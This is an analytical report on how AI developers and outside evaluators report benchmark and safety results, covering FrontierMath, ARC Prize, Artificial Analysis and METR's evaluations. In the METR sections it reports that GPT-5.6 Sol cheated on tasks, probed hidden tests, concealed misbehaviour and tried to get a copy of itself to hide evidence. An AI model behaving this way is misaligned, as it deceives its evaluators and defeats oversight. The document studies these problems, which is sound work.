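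A high score is unwelcome on a test of dangerous knowledge, so selective reporting would favour low scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported their biology and chemistry tests for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used the checklist from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which lists selective testing and disclosure among the field's problems. All three reports failed seven of the checklist's criteria. None included a sample question from its tests, fully described how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

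One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. In OpenAI's version, the model had to pick the single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in an ability that worries biosecurity experts. But SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't departing from a published standard. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had modified another biology test.

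The second case is an actual omission, because Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Still, the added scores put the model at or above expert level, whereas Google's chart showed only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Google could have included the experts' scores for the virology test, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

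Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, and they think reporting has improved over the years. Other companies' reports from the same period were probably worse. But a developer could meet every criterion in the Transparency Index and the STREAM checklist and still leave out a whole benchmark. A company earns the Index's point for publishing capability evaluations whether it publishes five or fifty. STREAM's questions about test methods apply to the tests that appear in a report, and its summary checklist has no item for listing all the tests the company ran.

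### Is the omission systematic?

Critics often state as fact that developers hide their weak results, but they rarely measure how often this happens. Wohnig and colleagues describe how a developer could highlight favourable tests, but they don't count how many developers do so. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues say that providers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and don't disclose the rest. Their example is Gemini Pro's MMLU score, but Google had published that score, so it isn't evidence that any provider hid one.

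Even so, developers probably leave out some results that would hurt them, since nobody outside the company could know those results existed. It is harder to tell whether they leave out enough to change what a reader should think of a model.

Developers probably don't leave out famous benchmarks just because their model scored poorly. Readers assume that a leading company has run these benchmarks, outsiders can run many of them within days of a release, and competitors have an incentive to publish a rival's poor result in their own tables. A developer could hide such a score for a few weeks at most, though those are the weeks when journalists write about the model and many customers first try it.

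Developers do publish some losses, such as those in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1. These are some evidence against selective reporting, since Anthropic could have dropped those rows, but a developer that publishes narrow losses may still hide its worst ones. Dye's theory predicts that developers will publish many mediocre results, because silence would look worse. In the example where half of developers ran the test, those developers publish every score down to 41, well below the average.

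Developers can most easily leave out a benchmark when readers don't know whether to expect it. This is likely with new benchmarks and tests that the developer wrote itself. It is also likely with agentic benchmarks, which are expensive to run and sensitive to the harness, and for which *Evaluation Cards* found the largest share of scores with no source except the developer. Companies increasingly use agentic benchmarks to advertise their models as workers rather than chatbots. If a large company's launch table is missing a well-known, affordable benchmark on which models still differ, readers can take that as mildly bad news about the model, but they can conclude almost nothing from the absence of an obscure benchmark.

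## What agreements with benchmark organisations allow

A developer can't easily leave out a bad score if someone else runs the test and is free to publish it. That freedom depends on an agreement that outsiders rarely get to read.

The effect of such an agreement depends mostly on a few terms. The owner of the questions decides who may see them, and so who can practise on them. Whoever runs the test picks the harness and sees the failed attempts as well as the successes. A funder may get only a better benchmark, or it may get the questions, a say in the timing, or a tester that is afraid to displease it. A limit on the number of tests makes it harder to test many times and report only the best score (best-of-N). If the developer can withhold a result, the public will mostly see good ones. The publication date matters too, because a poor score published a month after a launch reaches far fewer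 customers.

### OpenAI's commission

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Such problems are expensive to write, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch's job adverts. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

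Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result. It couldn't show the questions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so no rival could run the test in-house. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the funder.

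These terms gave OpenAI no right to block publication of a bad score, so in that respect they are better than their reputation. The problems were that OpenAI had access to the questions and that few people knew it did.

The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, says that most contributors believed the questions would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3 on December 20. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its "support" in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read them.

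Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments under the post. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder, and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. In a later statement, Epoch accepted more of the blame, adding that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told some contributors but not others. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director Jaime Sevilla wrote that Epoch had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

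### A verbal promise not to train

Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted it would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept its word and researchers sometimes train on data without noticing. Someone replied that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

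Even a written promise would have left a large gap, because it covered only training. A company that holds the questions and answers can test each checkpoint on them and keep whichever training method does best. The questions would then influence the model without entering its training data. One commenter argued that most of a benchmark's value to a developer comes from this kind of use, because researchers can use scores from many small experimental models to decide what to try next, whereas a finished model's score shows how far they have got. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

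Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score for o3 was legitimate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that a set of such problems already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

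The planned set was also weaker than a true held-out set because OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements, though not the solutions, and a company with the statements could pay its own mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, a later and harder expansion of the benchmark, Epoch withheld some of the problem statements too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself.

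This split allows a simple test for cheating. If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28 problems that OpenAI had seen than on the 20 held-out ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did worse on those 28, solving three (11%) in at least one of two runs, compared with five of the held-out 20 (25%). With only eight solved problems, the difference could easily be chance, and the held-out problems may have been easier, but a large benefit from access would probably have shown up. The result concerns a later model and doesn't settle what happened with o3.

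### Why Epoch's scores for o3 and o3-mini were lower

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch tested the released model the following April and measured about 10%. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three possible reasons Epoch gave for the difference between its score and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

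The difference in problems can't account for the whole gap. Suppose the larger set contains all 180 problems from the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on those 180 means the system solved about 45. Even if it failed all the other 110, it would still score 45/290, or 15.5%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives about 20%, almost twice what Epoch measured.

Choosing a lucky checkpoint can't explain the gap either. If a model's true success rate is 10%, its score on 180 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score at most about 13 or 14% on average.

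Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had also changed o3 after the December demonstration, optimising the released model for speed, cost and everyday use (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*).

The best evidence on o3-mini comes from Glazer's comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity. Glazer had the model's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run, which was extremely long. The model used the extra length to work through objections to its own reasoning, correct mistakes and backtrack until it settled on an approach. Glazer was fairly sure that no customer could get this performance from the public version.

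He also pointed out that OpenAI had given two scores in each of its announcements, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch measured 10% and 11%, close to the lower scores. So OpenAI had published a figure near what customers would get, but most people remembered the higher one.

Long reasoning explains both o3-mini's high score and its similar results on hard and easy problems, and the public evidence for it is much better than the evidence for leaked answers. The similar results could look suspicious because a model that had memorised answers would show them too. OpenAI reported 28% on Tier 3, then the hardest tier of problems, barely below the model's overall 32%, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest problems than on the rest. But Glazer found many long passages of error and correction, which a memorising model would not need. He worked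 for an organisation that OpenAI was paying, so a sceptic may want more than his word.

The agreement did some good here. Epoch was free to publish, and did publish, a score less than half as high as the one reported by its funder, OpenAI. If OpenAI had run the only tests, customers would have had to guess which of its two scores applied to them.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and name the funder when it released them. Epoch has since applied the equal-access rule to a collection of unsolved research problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, any company can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch commits to granting access uniformly and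 never exclusively.

Epoch AI couldn't apply the same rules to the original benchmark because OpenAI owned the problems. As of November 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still carries a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Epoch found errors in 147 of the original 350 questions (42%). In June 2026 it corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. Keeping the questions secret meant that nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found most of these errors.

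Epoch runs its own tests on FrontierMath, publishes its instructions to the model, and limits each attempt to a million tokens of input and output. In June 2026 it measured 87% for Claude Fable 5 on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch doesn't always need a developer's help to run these tests. When technical issues kept it from testing GPT-5.2 Pro through OpenAI's API, it entered the math problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the model solved 15 of 48, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

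OpenAI publishes scores too. Its September 2026 launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the last problem was solved less than three weeks later. With scores this high, Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

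Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so a small change in the number solved changes the percentage a lot. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. Claude Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score started at 87.8% (36 problems), fell to 78% (32) within three hours, and was 83% (34) the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by one problem and recovered. Astra's score didn't change, so its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled for a while and then shrank. OpenAI later restored Fable's original 87.8%.

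A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that OpenAI had made the changes to give its best estimate. OpenAI also raised two Claude scores on a health benchmark, so not all of the revisions favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late updates but wanted companies to report what had changed about the test whenever they revise a score. The FrontierMath agreement terms that Epoch has described don't cover how OpenAI presents its rivals' scores.

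### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize also takes money from the companies it tests. When it set up its programme for verifying scores, it announced donations from five AI labs towards developing ARC-AGI-3. The labs got much less in return than OpenAI got from Epoch. Under ARC Prize's testing policy as of late November 2026, donors receive no private questions and have no say in what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. It lists all donors publicly and counts free computing as a donation.

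ARC Prize's board members and staff must also declare any shares they hold in a lab whose models it tests, and any advisory roles or past or pending jobs there. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about that lab's tests or results. Three outside academics review the policy and methods but don't check each result. ARC Prize relies on its own staff and board to enforce the recusal rule, and outsiders would have trouble noticing a breach.

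Outside testers of a closed model must send their questions to the developer's servers, where the company could save them. ARC Prize's policy on *data retention* therefore requires each provider to agree to keep none of the data. ARC Prize admits that some questions may leak anyway, so it calls the set "semi-private". To detect leaks, it compares scores on public and private tasks. If a model's private score rises towards its score on the easier public tasks, the private tasks may have leaked. ARC Prize also plans a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

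ARC Prize uses a single run for each evaluation, so a developer can't ask for five runs and advertise the best. However, one run gives a noisier score than an average of several would. ARC Prize also often tests a model at several reasoning levels, and the developer can still quote the highest score, as OpenAI did with Astra. If ARC Prize leaves out a level, it promises to disclose this and give the reason.

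ARC Prize's policy sets a *cost cap* of $10,000 per run, which should stop a developer from buying a record with enormous amounts of computing. Yet each of the 12 Astra results that ARC Prize published in September cost more than that, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. The policy contains no exception that would explain this. Perhaps ARC Prize wrote the cap for its older, cheaper benchmarks and hasn't updated it.

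ARC Prize also tells developers that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback to improve a model. This is the clause that most directly addresses best-of-N, but it sets no numerical limit, so it's unclear whether a lab with three candidate models could have all three tested.

ARC Prize commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's public release. If the model is already public, the 30 days start when the evaluation ends. Donors can't delay publication further. A developer that submits a model before launch therefore can't keep the score private after launch, whatever the result. Arena, by comparison, lets a developer end the test of an unreleased model at any time.

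The 30-day rule allows a good score to come out on launch day and a poor one four weeks later. However, ARC Prize promises a standard schedule, and a pattern of publishing poor scores late would be easy to spot over several launches.

The more serious gap concerns models that are never released. The 30 days for an unreleased model start only when it is released, so a developer could submit a model, see a low score, and cancel the launch, and ARC Prize would have no duty to publish. The same applies to variants that a lab tests but doesn't release. Suppose a lab tested three variants, each with a true score of 75%, on 100 tasks and released the one that scored highest. Its published score would be up to 3.7 points too high on average, and readers wouldn't know that the other two existed.

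The December version of o3 shows how this gap could work. OpenAI never released it, so under the current wording, the deadline for publishing its record score would still not have arrived. ARC Prize was free to publish the score, but today's rule would not have required it to publish a bad one. It's also unclear whether releasing a different model under the same name would start the 30 days.

ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements with some developers, which it says are mainly meant to protect the private questions. The policy doesn't make clear whether such an agreement could also keep secret the fact that a test took place.

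If a developer targets the private tasks or otherwise manipulates a result, ARC Prize can remove the score, announce the removal, and ban the developer, permanently if necessary. These penalties matter to a company that wants to appear on the leaderboard, but they apply only to policy violations, and dropping a weak variant without disclosing it doesn't clearly violate the policy.

### Artificial Analysis and its unidentified accounts

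Some of Artificial Analysis's customers build the models it ranks. Its founders told Latent Space that it has two main sources of income. Large companies subscribe to its reports on questions such as whether to rent computer chips or pay for a hosted model. Businesses, including AI companies, pay it to run private benchmarks. The public website is free, and no company pays to be listed or can buy a better result.

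The founders started the site as a side project and paid for the tests themselves, spending hundreds of dollars in total. Testing now costs far more, partly because of the repeated runs. Labs apparently cover some of the cost, since the answer to a question about discounts and special deals was "there is a mix".

Private benchmarking creates a conflict of interest, because a testing company might lose a lab as a customer if it publishes a low score for the lab's model. A lab could also pay to have four candidate models tested, release the best one, and keep the other scores to itself. This probably adds little to what labs can already do, since they can run most of the same benchmarks themselves.

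Artificial Analysis's main safeguard is to repeat its tests on the public model without notice, which it calls its *mystery shopper* policy. It uses accounts that aren't on its own web domain, so labs can't tell them from other customers' accounts. It tells all the labs that it does this, which is sensible because a lab that expects a check has less reason to cheat.

The method would detect a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4, provided that the difference showed up in the tests. It can't detect a very small one, because the overall index has a margin of error of about one point, so two measurements of the same model can differ by about 1.4 points by chance. The accounts also can't detect best-of-N, because the public and private versions will match if the lab sells the variant that scored best.

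Artificial Analysis has published results unfavourable to developers that gave it early access. Its article on GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of office work adapted from an OpenAI dataset. Artificial Analysis measured the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 59%, close to OpenAI's figure of 57.9%.

The same article shows how much an outside tester's choices matter. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra had 61.2 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 4.5 behind Claude Fable 5.1 and barely ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis had Astra level with Fable 5.1 at 53 points and six ahead of Sol. All three scores had dropped, so Artificial Analysis had presumably changed the tests in the index. It has good reasons to do this from time to time, because old tests saturate.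 But an evaluator that changes its index after seeing the results can produce a selection effect, even if no developer asked for the change. Readers can guard against this by checking the individual test scores, which Artificial Analysis also publishes.

### What each set of terms prevents

| Term | FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | ARC Prize | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the questions | OpenAI owns the 300 it commissioned first | ARC Prize | Mostly other organisations; some are its own |
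| Who pays | OpenAI paid for the problems | Donors, including AI labs | Subscribers and private clients, including AI companies |
| Who runs the test | Epoch; OpenAI also runs it in-house | ARC Prize | Artificial Analysis |
| How often a developer may test | OpenAI: no known limit on the problems it holds | No number, but repeated rounds discouraged | No known limit; private tests are for sale |
| Can a released model's score stay hidden? | Epoch may publish a score for any model | No, if ARC Prize has tested it | A developer can't prevent a test of a public model |
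| When the score appears | Epoch decides | Within 30 days of release | Often on launch day |
| Check on the model supplied | Epoch tests public versions | None in the policy | Accounts that labs can't identify |

The terms are most effective at stopping a developer from leaving out a bad score for a model that is already on sale. Epoch and Artificial Analysis can test such a model as ordinary customers, and ARC Prize has to publish its results once it has tested one. But none of them has to test every model. ARC Prize generally limits its verified leaderboard to commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so a small developer's claimed score on the public tasks can go unverified for a long time.

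All three also limit a developer's choice of harness, because the tester picks it. ARC Prize's two labelled scores for Astra are useful for this reason. But the labels don't bind the developer, and OpenAI put only the higher score in its launch table.

ARC Prize gives the best protection against practice on the test questions, since no lab owns them and providers agree not to store them. FrontierMath gives less protection against practice by OpenAI, except on the problems that Epoch has kept to itself. Many of the benchmarks Artificial Analysis runs are public, so any developer can practise on them.

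None of these arrangements reliably prevents a lab from testing several unreleased variants of a model and reporting only the best score. OpenAI can run its FrontierMath problems on as many checkpoints as it likes, and ARC Prize discourages repeated testing but sets no limit. In June 2025, Epoch was considering whether to test models for labs before their release. Sevilla thought Epoch would learn a lot from the work, but he saw a related danger that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it found.

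## What agreements with safety evaluators and governments allow

The confidentiality agreements that worried Epoch's director are routine in safety testing. Outside evaluators test whether a new model could, for example, do AI research on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers cite the results as evidence that a model is safe to release, so a biased report would probably understate what the model can do.

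The evaluator with the longest public record is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR depends on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though they have given it large amounts of free model access. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic began informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR said it had no formal arrangements with developers yet but thought outside evaluators should have them.

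### OpenAI's right of approval

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day the model came out. In a note on its independence, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR's Lucas Sato said in a comment that the public version left out details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. According to Sato, none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

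METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An outsider who only sends prompts to a model can't tell, for instance, whether the developer has trained it to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Because METR withheld some of the wording, readers had to trust both OpenAI's answers and METR's judgement of them.

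The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had the same two conditions. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire on risk. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information but would not have approval over conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had become public.

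OpenAI's legal rights were broader than this understanding. METR warned that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. This right matters only when an evaluator reaches an alarming conclusion, because a developer has no reason to block a reassuring one.

The published post suggests that OpenAI's review was light. METR reported that Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had run in the same harness, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. It also mentioned incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If OpenAI had used its approval mainly to protect its image, it would probably have cut these passages first.

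### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, an estimate of the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol's cheating made METR's estimate almost useless. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

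The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR excludes the tasks where the model cheated, the rate is two out of five, or 40%. The long tasks largely determine where the success rate crosses 50%, so changes of this size can move the estimated horizon by a factor of ten or more.

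None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for finding an answer key. Leaving cheats out removed all of METR's data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different numbers.

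METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. A developer that had run the same test could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, citing METR's standard method, and the number would have been accurate.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion.

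### Publication without approval

A month before the Sol evaluation, METR published a larger report on freer terms, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop.

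The companies had no right to approve this report. They decided which of their private facts METR could disclose and received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

METR had also allowed any company to withdraw silently before the company approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found. This could produce a selection effect among companies, much like the one among private variants on Arena.

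METR disclosed two other limits. It told readers about redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not closely connected to the main question. Cutting weak criticism is reasonable, but METR did not mention doing the same with weak claims that flattered a company.

Developers and evaluators renegotiated these terms in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions,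 and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that let a developer bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds access close to an employee's, which six METR staff members have, along with company laptops and office space. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, is in the lowest tier.

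OpenAI's first experiment with evaluators inside the company had stricter terms. In July and August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal that it had done so.

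Even without a veto, a developer can remove much of the evidence from an evaluator's report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development (R&D). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

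Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. Readers learned the uncomfortable conclusion that development had become about twice as fast, but they have little evidence to judge it by.

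The terms of METR's recent work differ mainly in what the developer could remove and whether METR could reveal it:

| METR's work | Developer's power over the public text | What METR could reveal about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | A METR employee listed them in a comment |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval; companies could redact private facts or leave silently | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
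| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | METR reported that it made no changes it considered problematic |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | Summary only; OpenAI could redact it | Nothing |
| Anthropic's pace of development, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | That it redacted, and whether findings depended on it |

### Days instead of weeks

A right to publish is less useful if the evaluator has too little time to find anything. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators had disclosed. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. Many launches are missing because nobody disclosed how long the outside tests took. The table adds Claude Opus 5.5, for which METR disclosed its own access.

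| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
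| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Few of the disclosed tests lasted nearly that long. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1, the 17th working day. It had about 20 working days only if its access continued until the day before the release.

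Short tests are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one the model lacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with three weeks or less can try basic prompts and existing benchmarks, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat a failed run. The model may then look weaker than it is, which suits a developer that hopes for a low score. Longer tests can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version.

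Charnock and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to describe access more precisely, because the EU code asks only for "appropriate" access. They propose three levels:

- At the first, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. They think this might be enough for a minor update.
- At the second, the evaluator can also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on its own data. This might suit a large jump in ability.
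- At the third, the evaluator has full access to the model's internal activity and comprehensive information about its data, safeguards and earlier tests. They suggest this for models whose release depends on the result.

The second level could make scores more accurate and safer to rely on. If a model has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can sometimes read that number directly, instead of asking the question many times to estimate it. Training the model further also helps an evaluator find abilities that its refusals would normally hide.

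The proposal defines levels of access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they are told and how long they have. The levels don't cover the right to publish, so a developer could offer the highest level and still insist on approving the report.

An evaluator can also refuse to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. The public got no findings from Apollo, but this avoided the risk that readers would be reassured by a hurried test.

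### The tester's findings in the developer's words

Most people who know about an outside evaluation probably learned of it from the developer's launch material. Anthropic said in the executive summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model was far from replacing the company's research staff and that internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that findings from external testing were "consistent with this determination".

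METR (2026) described its part in that testing more narrowly. It ran five tasks during ten working days of access, called the evaluation preliminary, and said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text in the system card.

Both accounts can be accurate, since a test's results can be consistent with a claim without the test being a good check of it. But a reader who stopped at the summary could easily believe that an outsider had confirmed Anthropic's position on the threshold. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's text and evidently didn't remove the caveat, so the accounts differ in emphasis, and anyone who read further could discover this.

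Six weeks later METR published the results of its much deeper investigation, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about self-improving AI. METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

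The system card could still be right despite these numbers. If AI caused slightly more than half of the increase from normal to double speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to a little over 1.5 times normal, which is below Anthropic's threshold. METR's estimate also has a wide range. But the new estimate shows that readers could not rely much on the sentence about consistent findings.

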